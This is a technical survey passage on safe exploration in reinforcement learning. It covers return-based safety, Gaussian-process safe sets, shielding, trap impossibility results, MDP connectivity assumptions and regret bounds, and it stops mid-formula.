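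This probability covers the whole run at once, including the steps taken while the learner is still exploring. A barrier certificate gives such a bound for one fixed policy in a known system, but a learner has to achieve it while its policy changes and some of the system is still unknown.

### Safe ground with no way back

In this example, a rover drives on two levels of ground, with cells A1 to A4 on the upper level and B1 to B4 directly below them. It can move sideways on either level and can drop from A1, A2 or A3 to the cell below, but it can't climb back up the ledge. The only way up is a two-way ramp between B4 and A4. The rover sinks in any cell with a firmness below 2.

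Suppose every cell is firm except B3. If the rover drops into B1, it doesn't sink, and it can drive between B1 and B2 indefinitely. But the ramp is on the far side of B3, so the rover can never get back up. A learner that checked only whether B1 is firm would strand the rover. B3 has the opposite problem, because it is next to the ramp but the rover would sink in it. The learner therefore has to check separately that a state is safe and that the rover can return from it.

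*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. In the paper's analogy, a safe learner is like a skier who avoids slopes into a valley with no lift. The learner has a home state and a belief, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities. It explores until a random recall time, then switches to a return policy. Its exploration is safe at level $p$ if some return policy brings it home with probability at least $p$, averaged over the belief.

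The learner has to use the same return policy for every world it considers possible. Suppose the way home is to the left in half of these worlds and to the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is a dead end. The learner is then certain that a way home exists but has only an even chance of finding it.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of safe states is not enough when outcomes are random. For example, if each lap of a loop carries a 5 percent chance of falling into a pit, the chance of getting home is 81 percent after four laps and 77 percent after five. If that chance must be at least 80 percent, the learner may drive the loop four times but not five, although both plans visit the same states.

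Deciding whether a safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead plan with the average transition probabilities and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If an action's success probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7, and failure always leads to the same other state, the penalty is 0.1 each time the learner takes that action on the way back. This gives a lower bound on the chance of return that standard planning methods can handle. The method rejects some safe policies, but it was fast enough for grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

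### One expansion step

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes that the learner knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. A return path that works once therefore works every time, which removes the problem with repeated laps. Safety requires an unknown feature $r(s)$, here the firmness of the ground, to be at least a threshold $h$. The learner starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe and can move between freely.

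A Gaussian process turns noisy measurements into an interval for $r(s)$ at every state, and with high probability all the intervals contain the true values. Let $l(s)$ be the lower end of the interval. The learner also knows a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much $r$ can change per unit of distance $d$. A new state $s$ passes the safety test if some state $s'$ in the current safe set satisfies

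$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

The state $s$ must also be one move away from the safe set, and there must be a path from $s$ back to the safe set on which every state has passed the safety test.

Suppose the rover has measured the upper level and obtained lower bounds of 4, 3.5, 2.5 and 3.5 for A1 to A4. Firmness changes by at most 1 between neighbouring cells.

| Cell | Lower bound on firmness | Passes the safety test | One move away | Has a return path |
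|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B2 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B3 | 1.5 | No | Yes | Not checked |
| B4 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only B4 meets all three conditions. The rover drives down the ramp and measures the ground there. Suppose this raises the lower bound for B4 to 3.2. The bound for B3 is then 2.2, which is enough. This completes the path from B1 to the ramp, so B1, B2 and B3 join the safe set together.

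The algorithm, SafeMDP, looks for states where a favourable measurement would let a new state pass the safety test, then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain of them and measures there. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state that a learner could certify from the same start, up to a chosen measurement accuracy. They demonstrate it on digital terrain models, with a rover exploring an unknown map.

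### Unknown dynamics on a single run

A learner that doesn't know where its actions will take it can't use a map to check that it has a way back. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow for unknown dynamics by growing a region of attraction, but Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this method relies on a manual reset at every time step.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, remove the resets. Their learner knows the constraints, such as where the walls are, but not the function $f$ in

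$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)+\eta_k,$$

where the noise $\eta_k$ never exceeds a known size $\bar\eta$. A Gaussian process narrows $f$ down to a set of plausible functions. The learner also has an initial safe set, in which a known policy can keep it for any plausible $f$.

Before it acts, the algorithm, SageDynX, looks for a plan that satisfies all the constraints and ends in the safe set, whichever plausible function is true and whatever the noise. It doesn't have to complete this fallback plan, because it can replan from its current state once it has new data. It returns to the safe set only when it finds nothing informative nearby or has finished exploring.

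As a simplified example, consider a car 20 metres from a wall whose brakes slow it by between 4 and 6 metres per second every second. If the safe set consists of standing still, the car may go no faster than $\sqrt{2\times4\times20}\approx12.6$ metres per second, because it must be able to stop before the wall even if the brakes slow it by only 4. If braking tests narrow the range to between 5.4 and 5.6, the limit at this distance rises to 14.7 metres per second. The car doesn't have to stop between tests, as long as it could always stop before reaching the wall.

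To explore, SageDynX chooses a plan that would reach a state with high uncertainty if some plausible function were the true one. If the real system reaches that state, the learner gets the intended measurement. If it misses by more than noise can explain, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the path, and the data from that part are also informative.

To guarantee a measurement where the uncertainty is at least $\epsilon_c$, the planned state has to have an uncertainty of at least

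$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w\left(\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^i\right)(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)$$

for a plan of $H$ steps. Here $L$ bounds how fast two paths can separate under the plan's feedback, and $L_w$ bounds how fast the uncertainty changes from state to state. Take $\epsilon_c=0.01$, $L_w=0.1$ and no noise. With ten steps, $\epsilon_d$ is 0.026 if $L=1$ and 0.19 if $L=1.5$. With twenty steps and $L=1.5$, it is about 20, so the learner could stop exploring while its model was still very poor. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge this exponential dependence on the horizon when $L>1$. Plans with feedback that keeps $L$ below 1 avoid it.

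SageDynX stops exploring when the reward it can guarantee is close to the highest reward that any plausible function allows. Prajapat and colleagues prove that it stops after a bounded number of model updates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the run satisfies every constraint throughout, and the final plan is within a constant multiple of a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best plan in the comparison class. Noise limits how small $\epsilon$ can be. The plans are compared by their reward over a finite period that ends in the safe set, not by the average reward of an unlimited run.

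For a common type of Gaussian process and a state with $n$ dimensions, the number of updates is of order $\epsilon^{-2}(\ln(1/\epsilon))^{2n}$. Prajapat and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least order $\epsilon^{-2}(\ln(1/\epsilon))^{n/2}$ samples. They describe the two as matching up to logarithmic factors, but with six dimensions and $\epsilon=0.01$, the expressions differ by a factor of about 900,000.

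In simulation, a drone with a six-dimensional state followed a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances, and a car followed a track. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either a learner that used only its initial data or one that explored before attempting the task. The learner that explored first did so for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, so some of its extra regret came from the design of the comparison. Calculating one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use. To reach this speed, the implementation checks each plan against a finite sample of plausible functions.

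### Returning to where a reset is possible

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) also requires both safety and return, but its learner gets back to its starting conditions through a reset. The learner chooses among controls described by a few parameters, such as the directions in which a vehicle accelerates. It uses the trajectories it has recorded to estimate the probability that a control keeps the system safe and the probability that the resulting trajectory ends in a region where a reset is possible. It tries a new control only if the lower confidence bounds on these probabilities are at least $1-\varepsilon$ and $1-\xi$, respectively. Among the controls that qualify, it picks the one it is most uncertain about.

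The safety condition limits the risk at each time separately, not over the whole trajectory. Brogat-Motte and colleagues define the safety level as the lowest probability of being safe at any single time in the trajectory. Suppose a trajectory has ten stretches, and in every run the system is unsafe during one of them, chosen at random. At any given time it is safe with probability 0.9, so it meets the condition for $\varepsilon=0.1$, even though every run includes a violation.

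The return condition also allows each trajectory to miss the reset region with probability up to $\xi$. With $\xi=0.1$, the chance that 100 independent trajectories all end in the reset region could be as low as 1 in 38,000. The theorem needs far more than 100 trajectories. For sufficiently smooth dynamics and an error target $\eta$, about $\eta^{-3}$ controls with about $\eta^{-9}$ trajectories each are enough. For $\eta=0.1$, this comes to a trillion trajectories in total, ignoring constants. Running them in a simulator is only slow, but on a real machine each one could end where no reset is possible.

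Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that moves in two dimensions, with strong disturbances in one patch. Stricter thresholds kept the learner to a smaller range of controls, and it learned little about the rest. Across 1,000 controls, the mean squared error of its predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 with both thresholds at 0.1 and 0.002 with no thresholds. Guessing 0.5 for every control would give an error of at most 0.25. The predictions are probably this poor because the method's estimates fall towards zero far from the data, which at least makes the learner too cautious there.

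### Starting from a policy trained elsewhere

If engineers have a simulator or old records, they can train a cautious policy before the real run and use it as the fallback. Wendl and colleagues do this in an algorithm called SOOPER. Their constraint is a budget $d$ for the expected discounted cost of an episode, where cost measures harm, such as contact with an obstacle. At each step, SOOPER calculates

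$$\Phi_t=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^tQ(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the learner takes action $a_t$ and the fallback policy takes over afterwards. The learner may take the action if $\Phi_t$ is below $d$; otherwise, the fallback policy acts. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the learner may take an action that adds an estimated 3 but not one that adds 5. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty, which shrinks as the learner collects data, so the learner can then take more actions.

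The learner trains its new policy inside its own model of the system. A simulated episode ends as soon as the rule would call the fallback, and the learner then receives the lowest reward that the fallback could plausibly earn from that point. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding the fallback only where it can earn more than that reward. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes the learner gather data that will widen its range of safe policies.

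Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode satisfies the budget and the regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma_N^{7/2}\log N\sqrt{N}$. As in the bound for NeoRL, $\Gamma_N$ measures how much the learner can still find out about the dynamics. With the Gaussian process used for that earlier calculation, two state dimensions, one action dimension and all constants set to 1, the bound drops below $N$ only after about $10^{65}$ episodes. In practice SOOPER learns much faster. It stayed within the budget on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy, and in five training runs on a real remote-controlled race car, where it roughly doubled the fallback's reward.

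These results rely on episodes, with the system reset to a new starting state after each one. Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single trajectory to future work. Removing the resets would not be enough, because the rule discounts cost from the start of the run. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash with a cost of 100 at step 1,000 adds only 0.004 to the total.

Like expected regret, a budget for expected cost permits rare disasters. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, a policy may crash in one episode out of 100.

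### Regret when the limits matter

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove a regret bound for a constrained system without episodes. The system is one-dimensional,

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t,$$

with $a$ and $b$ unknown and a quadratic cost. The learner must keep the expected next state, $ax_t+bu_t$, between two known limits. If the noise $w_t$ has a maximum size, this is equivalent to keeping the state itself between wider limits. With normally distributed noise, however, no controller can keep the state itself within fixed limits forever. When the expected next state is exactly at the upper limit, the actual one exceeds it half the time.

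Earlier work compared the learner with the best controller of the form $u=-Kx$ that always satisfies the constraint. Schiffer and Janson compare it with a stronger controller, which follows $u=-Kx$ when this is safe and otherwise changes the action just enough to put the expected next state on the limit. For example, with $a=1.5$, $b=1$, $K=1$ and an upper limit of 1, the action $-3$ at $x=3$ would give an expected next state of 1.5, so the stronger controller applies $-3.5$ instead.

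With high probability, the algorithm satisfies the constraint at every step and has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $T^{2/3}$ in earlier work. Over a million steps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The earlier results also cover systems with more dimensions, but only with bounded noise.

A constraint can speed up learning. Under $u=-Kx$, the next state is $(a-bK)x$ plus noise, so the learner can estimate only the combination $a-bK$ from the data. When the constraint changes some of the actions, they are no longer all proportional to $x$, and the learner can estimate $a$ and $b$ separately without extra experiments. If the constraint rarely changes the actions, the problem is close to the unconstrained one, for which $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible rate.

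A way back always exists in this model. Actions have no maximum size, so the single action $u=-ax/b$ brings the expected next state to zero from any state $x$. The learner only has to estimate $a$ and $b$ accurately enough to use it.

### Shields and shared returns

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) checks each action before the learner takes it. The method predicts what would happen if the learner took the action and a backup controller then ran for a fixed number of steps. It allows the action only if, with high probability, the system would stay safe and return to a set in which the backup controller can keep it. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. As with the guards for queues, the proof does not depend on the learned policy.

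The permitted failure probabilities add up, as in the barrier bound for a run of limited length, so at $10^{-5}$ per step the bound guarantees nothing after 100,000 steps. The permitted probability can instead shrink over time so that the sum stays finite. But with a total of at most 0.01, under the schedule Goodall suggests, the permitted probability is only about $10^{-15}$ at the millionth step, and the method's Gaussian approximation would have to be accurate for probabilities that small.

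*Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints* (Moreno, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) studies a return condition for a group of similar agents. A periodic policy brings the distribution of their states back to where it began after a fixed number of steps. For example, if half of a fleet of vans starts at each of two depots, all the vans may swap depots, because each depot will still have half the fleet. The learner's periodic regret combines its losses with its failure to restore the distribution, and grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. This result covers groups of two or more agents, but it only keeps failures to return small on average, so it doesn't protect an individual van from getting stuck.

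### When the assumptions fail

All the methods that certify safety need something safe to start from. Brogat-Motte and colleagues need only one safe control, and Turchetta and colleagues can start from a single state with an action that leads back to it. But a learner that starts with so small a safe set may never be able to expand it. If the rover knew only A3, with a lower bound of 2.5, every neighbouring cell would have a lower bound of 1.5 and fail the test.

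SageDynX needs an initial set of safe states. A known policy must keep the system in this set under every plausible dynamics function, and the learner must be able to steer between any two states in it. The near-optimality result also requires the learner to already know the dynamics in the set accurately. Prajapat and colleagues suggest building the set by sampling plausible functions and finding a Lyapunov function common to all of them. A shared drift condition then provides the initial safe set. If this set is not safe, every later plan that relies on returning to it is unsafe too.

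The learner uses the regularity bound to estimate the safety of states it hasn't measured from those it has. Suppose the rover assumes that firmness changes by at most 1 per cell when it can change by 2. After measuring B4, it calculates a lower bound of 2.2 for B3, but the true firmness could be 1.2, in which case the rover would sink. If it assumes 2 from the start, the only lower-level cell that passes the safety test is B1, which has no certified way back, so the rover stays on the upper level. Brogat-Motte and colleagues recommend overestimating the bound when in doubt, which is safe but slows exploration and may end it, as it does for the rover.

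The methods also need calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the true system lies within the model's error bounds with the stated probability. The theory derives these bounds from known limits on the noise and on the complexity of the dynamics, but implementations often estimate those limits from the same data used to fit the model. SOOPER's implementation instead measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, which can all agree on a wrong prediction. Goodall reports safety violations early in training, before the model was well calibrated. A learner that has only a single run most needs protection at this stage.

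Calibration can also be lost later. SafeMDP and SageDynX keep all their past error bounds, so a state or plan that was once certified stays certified. This is correct for a system that never changes. But if a car's tyres wear down, these methods still use measurements from when the tyres were new as proof that the car can brake in time.

### What the learner never reaches

Even if every assumption holds, some safe behaviour remains out of reach. Prajapat and colleagues compare SageDynX only with policies it could reach by gradually changing its initial safe ones, without passing through an unsafe policy. Suppose a drone can fly safely around either side of an obstacle but initially knows only the left route. Gradually shifting that route to the right would take it through the obstacle, so the learner may never discover the right route, even if it is much shorter. Brogat-Motte and colleagues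 likewise note that their exploration may stop at the edge of the connected region around the initial control.

A poor backup controller can restrict the learner even more. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall's shield overrode the learner at every step. The robot stayed upright and earned the full reward for doing so, but it never used anything the learner had learned about hopping. Goodall attributes this to the backup controller and to the small set of states from which it could guarantee recovery.

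Requiring a way back also rules out one-way moves that would increase the learner's reward. If the rover earned 1 per step on the upper level and could earn 2 per step on a lower level with no ramp, the best policy would be to drop down and stay there. A learner that must always be able to return would miss out on 1 unit of reward per step forever, unless someone who knows the terrain, such as a mentor, told it to drop down.

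## Traps: what no learner can guarantee

A rover that must always be able to return never reaches the bottom of a one-way drop. Without that rule it can jump, but if it knows nothing about the ground below, it may land somewhere better or somewhere it earns no reward for the rest of the run. No learning algorithm does well in both cases, which can be proved in a few lines.

Suppose the learner's first action is to go left or right. In one environment, left leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, and right leads to Hell, where it is always 0. In the other environment, Heaven and Hell are swapped. The learner cannot leave either state. An early version of this pair appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

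Let $p$ be the probability that the learner goes left. It has observed nothing yet, so $p$ is the same in both environments. The best policy collects $T$ in $T$ steps. The learner's expected regret is therefore $(1-p)T$ if Heaven is on the left and $pT$ if it is on the right. These add up to $T$, and so

$$\max\{(1-p)T,\;pT\}\ge\frac T2.$$

A learner that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of exactly $T/2$ in both environments, and no other learner has a better worst case. With ten doors and Heaven behind only one of them, every learner's worst-case expected regret is at least $0.9\,T$.

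More data can't improve this bound, because all the data arrive after the choice. A million steps in Hell will show that the choice was wrong, but the learner can't use that information. More computing power doesn't help either, since the learner has the same information in both environments when it chooses.

Waiting does not help either. Suppose the learner can also wait, which gives a reward of 1/2 per step and no information. If it waits for $k$ steps and then picks a side, waiting adds $k/2$ to its regret in each environment, and picking the wrong side adds $T-k$ in one of them. The two regrets still sum to $T$. If it waits forever, its regret is $T/2$ in both.

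The learner needs outside information. If it starts with good reason to be 99 percent sure that Heaven is on the left, going left has an expected regret of $0.01\,T$. This is much less than $T/2$, but it still grows in proportion to $T$, and it depends on the 99 percent being right. A known safe set or a mentor's advice can also provide the information.

A drift condition would rule out the problem if it held for every policy and its set $S$ were a single state. Every policy would then return the system to that state in finite expected time, so the learner could try the other side later. Heaven and Hell can't satisfy such a condition. The system never leaves either state, so a Lyapunov function can't decrease there, and $S$ would have to contain both states instead of one. A drift condition for just one policy isn't enough, because that policy may lead into the trap, like the one that walks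 a robot into a pit.

More generally, whether a learner can succeed depends on the whole class of environments it has to handle. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that if some policy's average reward converges to the optimum in every environment of a class, then so does the average reward of a Bayesian learner that plans with a weighted mixture of those environments. No such policy exists for the Heaven or Hell pair. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) extends the positive results beyond MDPs to countable classes of environments that meet certain stability or recoverability conditions.

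### What each structural assumption allows

For finite MDPs, researchers usually exclude traps by assuming something about which states connect to which.

| Assumption | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Under each policy, the system can settle in only one group of states | A queue with a size limit that sometimes empties under every policy |
| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | A rover on level ground |
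| Weakly communicating | As above, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy | The same rover, delivered by a one-way ramp |
| Multichain | None | A rover above a ledge with no way back up |

Unichain and communicating MDPs are both special cases of weakly communicating ones, but neither class contains the other. The level-ground rover is communicating, but if it can stand still, it isn't unichain, because a policy of never moving leaves it wherever it started.

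In a communicating MDP, a learner can recover from any mistake. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gives an algorithm that needs no resets and has expected regret

$$K(M)\log T+o(\log T),$$

where the constant $K(M)$ measures how hard the MDP $M$ is to learn. It is the lowest cost at which a learner can gather enough evidence to rule out every alternative MDP that would call for a different policy. No algorithm that does reasonably well on all communicating MDPs can have a smaller constant. Squaring the length of the run roughly doubles this regret. But the result holds only in the limit, so it gives no bound on the cost of the first thousand or million steps.

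Bounds for a run of fixed length grow like $\sqrt T$, because they have to cover the hardest MDP for that length. They no longer need a finite diameter. Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) covers weakly communicating MDPs by replacing the diameter with the bias span $H$, the largest difference in total reward that a better starting state can make under an optimal policy. Its main version needs to know a bound on $H$ in advance. Zamir and colleagues remove this requirement and prove a regret of at most

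$$\sqrt{(H+1)SAT}+H^2S^3A,$$

up to constants and logarithms, for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The first term has the best possible order, and it dominates much sooner than in earlier work. With ten states, two actions and a span of 10, the bound reaches the optimal rate after about 200,000 steps. For the previous efficient algorithm with this rate and no prior knowledge, the corresponding figure was about $10^{56}$. Not knowing the span still has a price, since the start-up term then has to grow like $H^2$ instead of $H$.

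Another possible goal is to end the run with a good policy, even if regret is high along the way. Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, prove the first guarantees of this kind for a single run in a weakly communicating MDP. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best average reward, one of their methods needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps, and another, which adjusts the policy directly, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$.

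Their learner collects data with a fixed policy that gives every action some probability. The learner eventually enters the communicating part of the system and stays there. Each time it returns to a state and repeats an action, it gets an independent sample of what follows, as if the system had been reset to that state. These returns can take a long time. In a corridor of 20 cells where one of two actions moves forward and the other leads back to the start, a learner that picks at random needs about 1 million steps on average to reach the last cell from the first. The guarantee also doesn't limit the harm the policy does while collecting data.

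In *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) prove that a version of natural policy gradient has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, without a simulator. Earlier results of this kind assumed that the effect of the starting state fades quickly under every policy. This assumption fails for a system that alternates between states A and B, because its position always depends on where it started. But after $t$ steps, the share of time it has spent in A is within $1/(2t)$ of one half. Ganesh and Aggarwal's algorithm therefore averages over long batches of consecutive steps before each update.

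Instead of fast forgetting, they assume that every policy in the class they search is unichain. If such a system contains a trap, every policy in the class ends up in it, including the best one, so the learner loses only a limited amount of reward by falling in early. The condition applies only to policies in the class, so it is less restrictive than it looks. In a communicating system, every policy that gives each action at least a 1 percent chance satisfies it. If the class consists of these policies, the learner's regret is measured against the best of them.

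Heaven or Hell can occur in a multichain MDP. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) proposes learning methods for this case that require the transition graph, which shows the states that each action can lead to. From the graph, a learner can work out which regions it could stay in indefinitely and explore safely. The graph would show the rover's ledge to be a one-way drop. But if the two environments differ only in which side gives a reward of 1, they have the same graph, so the learner can tell that its choice is final but not which side to pick.

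### States that may be unreachable

The list of states that a designer gives the learner often includes some that can never occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of Breakout, a video game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. A wall missing only bricks from its middle is a valid image, but no sequence of moves produces it from a full wall.

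Such states cause problems for optimistic algorithms, which assume that an unvisited state gives the highest possible reward until the data show otherwise. UCRL, a standard algorithm of this kind, keeps trying to reach these states, and its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Ignoring all unvisited states would be just as bad, because the learner might never find the good ones.

Fruit and colleagues' algorithm, TUCRL, can rule out a route to unvisited states and later allow it again. At step $t$, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, it treats an action in a given state as a possible route to an unvisited state only if it has tried that action there at most about $\sqrt{t/SA}$ times. With ten states and two actions, this limit is 10 tries at step 2,000 and 100 at step 200,000. If the learner has tried an action 50 times without finding a new state, it rules out the route at step 2,000 but allows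 it again at step 200,000.

These repeated checks take up little time. In the same example, the learner spends at most about 9,000 of the first million steps on actions that it has tried this rarely. The total regret is at most of order

$$D_C\sqrt{\Gamma S_CAT}+D_C^2S^3A,$$

up to logarithms. Here $S_C$ counts the reachable states, $D_C$ is the diameter of the reachable part and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to.

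Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on a simulated taxi with 500 states, of which 100 are unreachable. UCRL's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task. Without the unreachable states, the two algorithms performed about equally well. The algorithms used error margins 100 times narrower than those in the proof, so the experiment supports the idea behind TUCRL more than the exact algorithm the proof covers.

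Fruit and colleagues assume that the learner can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach, so their claim that TUCRL works in any finite MDP without prior knowledge is too broad. TUCRL can handle high-reward states that the learner imagines but can never reach. It can't handle traps that the learner can enter but never leave. The assumption fails for the rover on the ledge even before it moves, because it could fall and be unable to return.

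Their impossibility result shows that even unreachable states have an unavoidable cost. A learner in state $x$ can take a safe action that pays 1/2 per step. It can also gamble, which pays nothing but leads with probability $\varepsilon$ to a state $y$, where it can earn 1 per step. If $\varepsilon=0$, the learner can never reach $y$. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do both of the following:

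- bring its regret below $T/6$ for every $\varepsilon>0$, after a number of steps that is at most polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$;
- keep its regret logarithmic in $T$, or a fixed power of the logarithm, if $\varepsilon=0$.

If $\varepsilon=0$, every gamble adds 1/2 to the regret, so a learner with logarithmic regret can gamble only about $\ln T$ times. But if $\varepsilon=0.01$, it needs about 100 gambles for a good chance of finding $y$. At a rate of $\ln T$, this takes $e^{100}$ steps, or about $3\times10^{43}$. A learner that gambles $\sqrt T$ times makes 100 gambles in 10,000 steps, but its regret keeps growing like $\sqrt T$ if $y$ is unreachable. Fruit and colleagues reasonably prefer the second learner, since nobody can wait $10^{43}$ steps. Boone's logarithmic bound assumes that every state is reachable, so it doesn't conflict with this result.

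### An agent that must try everything

Low regret may be too demanding a goal. A weaker one is for the learner to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that pursuing even this weaker goal can be fatal in a dangerous environment.

They consider agents that have to cope with every environment a computer could simulate, including ones that change over time. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, and let $V^{\pi}(h_{<t})$ be the average future reward under policy $\pi$, with less weight on later steps and a range from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

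$$V^{*}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to0\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

where $V^{*}$ is the best value attainable from the same history. An agent in a trap meets this condition easily, since no policy could do better there.

The result depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that in the real environment the agent's value never approaches 1:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

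Suppose an agent can press a button whenever a lamp is lit, and the lamp lights up infinitely often, but the agent presses the button seven times and never again. Now imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth press and pays the maximum reward forever after it. Nothing the agent has seen rules this environment out. Pressing the button there has value 1 whenever the lamp is lit, while the agent's value stays below 1 by at least a fixed margin, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every environment, it has to keep pressing the button forever. The same argument, with some extra steps, covers plans of any fixed length.

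If pressing the button destroys the agent with probability 0.01 each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed over an unlimited run unless the danger goes away. More generally, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recurring, recognisable situation remains in which some fixed plan would bring it about with at least a fixed probability. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time, covering situations that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

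In the theorem, an agent is called "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to do so. This outcome need not be as bad as the word suggests. A drone inside a padded cage, for example, may be unable to wreck itself and still do its whole job. The theorem is therefore compatible with safe operation if someone removes the danger from outside, such as by adding a guard that overrides every destructive plan.

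The proof needs the No Heaven Assumption because an agent that already earned nearly the maximum reward forever would have nothing to gain from another press. The assumption is mild, since it allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't do so almost all the time. Cohen and colleagues also report that the existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even when a heaven is within reach, so dropping the assumption wouldn't protect them.

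The demand to succeed in every computable environment matters more, because the agent must then consider worlds in which the eighth press of a button, or the eight-thousandth, leads to lasting high reward. A learner that considers only finite MDPs with known states can stop after enough failures, because the button works the same way each time in those MDPs. But this learner still has the same reason to try an action it has never taken, and a single try is enough to enter a deterministic trap.

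An agent can also give up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. The agent initially believes there is a one-half chance that the second action will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying that action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99 percent sure that the action will always give 0, and another try would lower the expected value to at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying, which saves it if the action is dangerous. But this depends on its initial beliefs, and different beliefs could have led it to continue.

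### Regret from where the learner stands

Regret along the learner's own path has a similar weakness. In a discounted version that Zamir and colleagues study, it is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\gamma(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl((1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s_t)-r_t\bigr),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V^*_\gamma(s_t)$ is the largest expected discounted reward from the learner's current state. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns this total into an average per step. Existing algorithms keep the sum below about $\sqrt{SAT/(1-\gamma)}$ in every finite MDP, traps included. With ten states, two actions and $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 45,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

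Rearranging the formula shows how it can be so forgiving. Let $\Delta_t$ be the discounted reward that the learner gives up for good by its choice at step $t$, compared with the best action in that state. Then

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}_\gamma(T)]=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[V^*_\gamma(s_{T+1})-V^*_\gamma(s_1)\bigr].$$

The last term is negative if the learner ends in a worse state than it started in. In Heaven or Hell with $\gamma=0.99$, going the wrong way gives up 100 units of discounted reward. But $V^*_\gamma$ also falls from 100 to 0, which takes 99 units off the total, so the learner's regret for the whole run is 1.

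A learner can repeat this mistake. Suppose there are ten one-way drops in a row, and each level's reward is 0.1 lower than that of the level above, from 1 at the top to 0 at the bottom. The learner earns nothing on the step when it drops and the full reward of its level on every other step. By this measure, its total regret is 5.5 once it reaches the bottom. If it gets there early in a run of a million steps, its regret compared with a policy that stayed at the top is nearly a million.

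Plaut and colleagues class both this measure and asymptotic optimality with the assumption that every error is recoverable.

The measure is still useful where recovery is possible. For weakly communicating MDPs, Zamir and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\le(1-\gamma)\,\|V^*_\gamma\|_{\mathrm{sp}}\,T+\mathrm{Regret}_\gamma(T),$$

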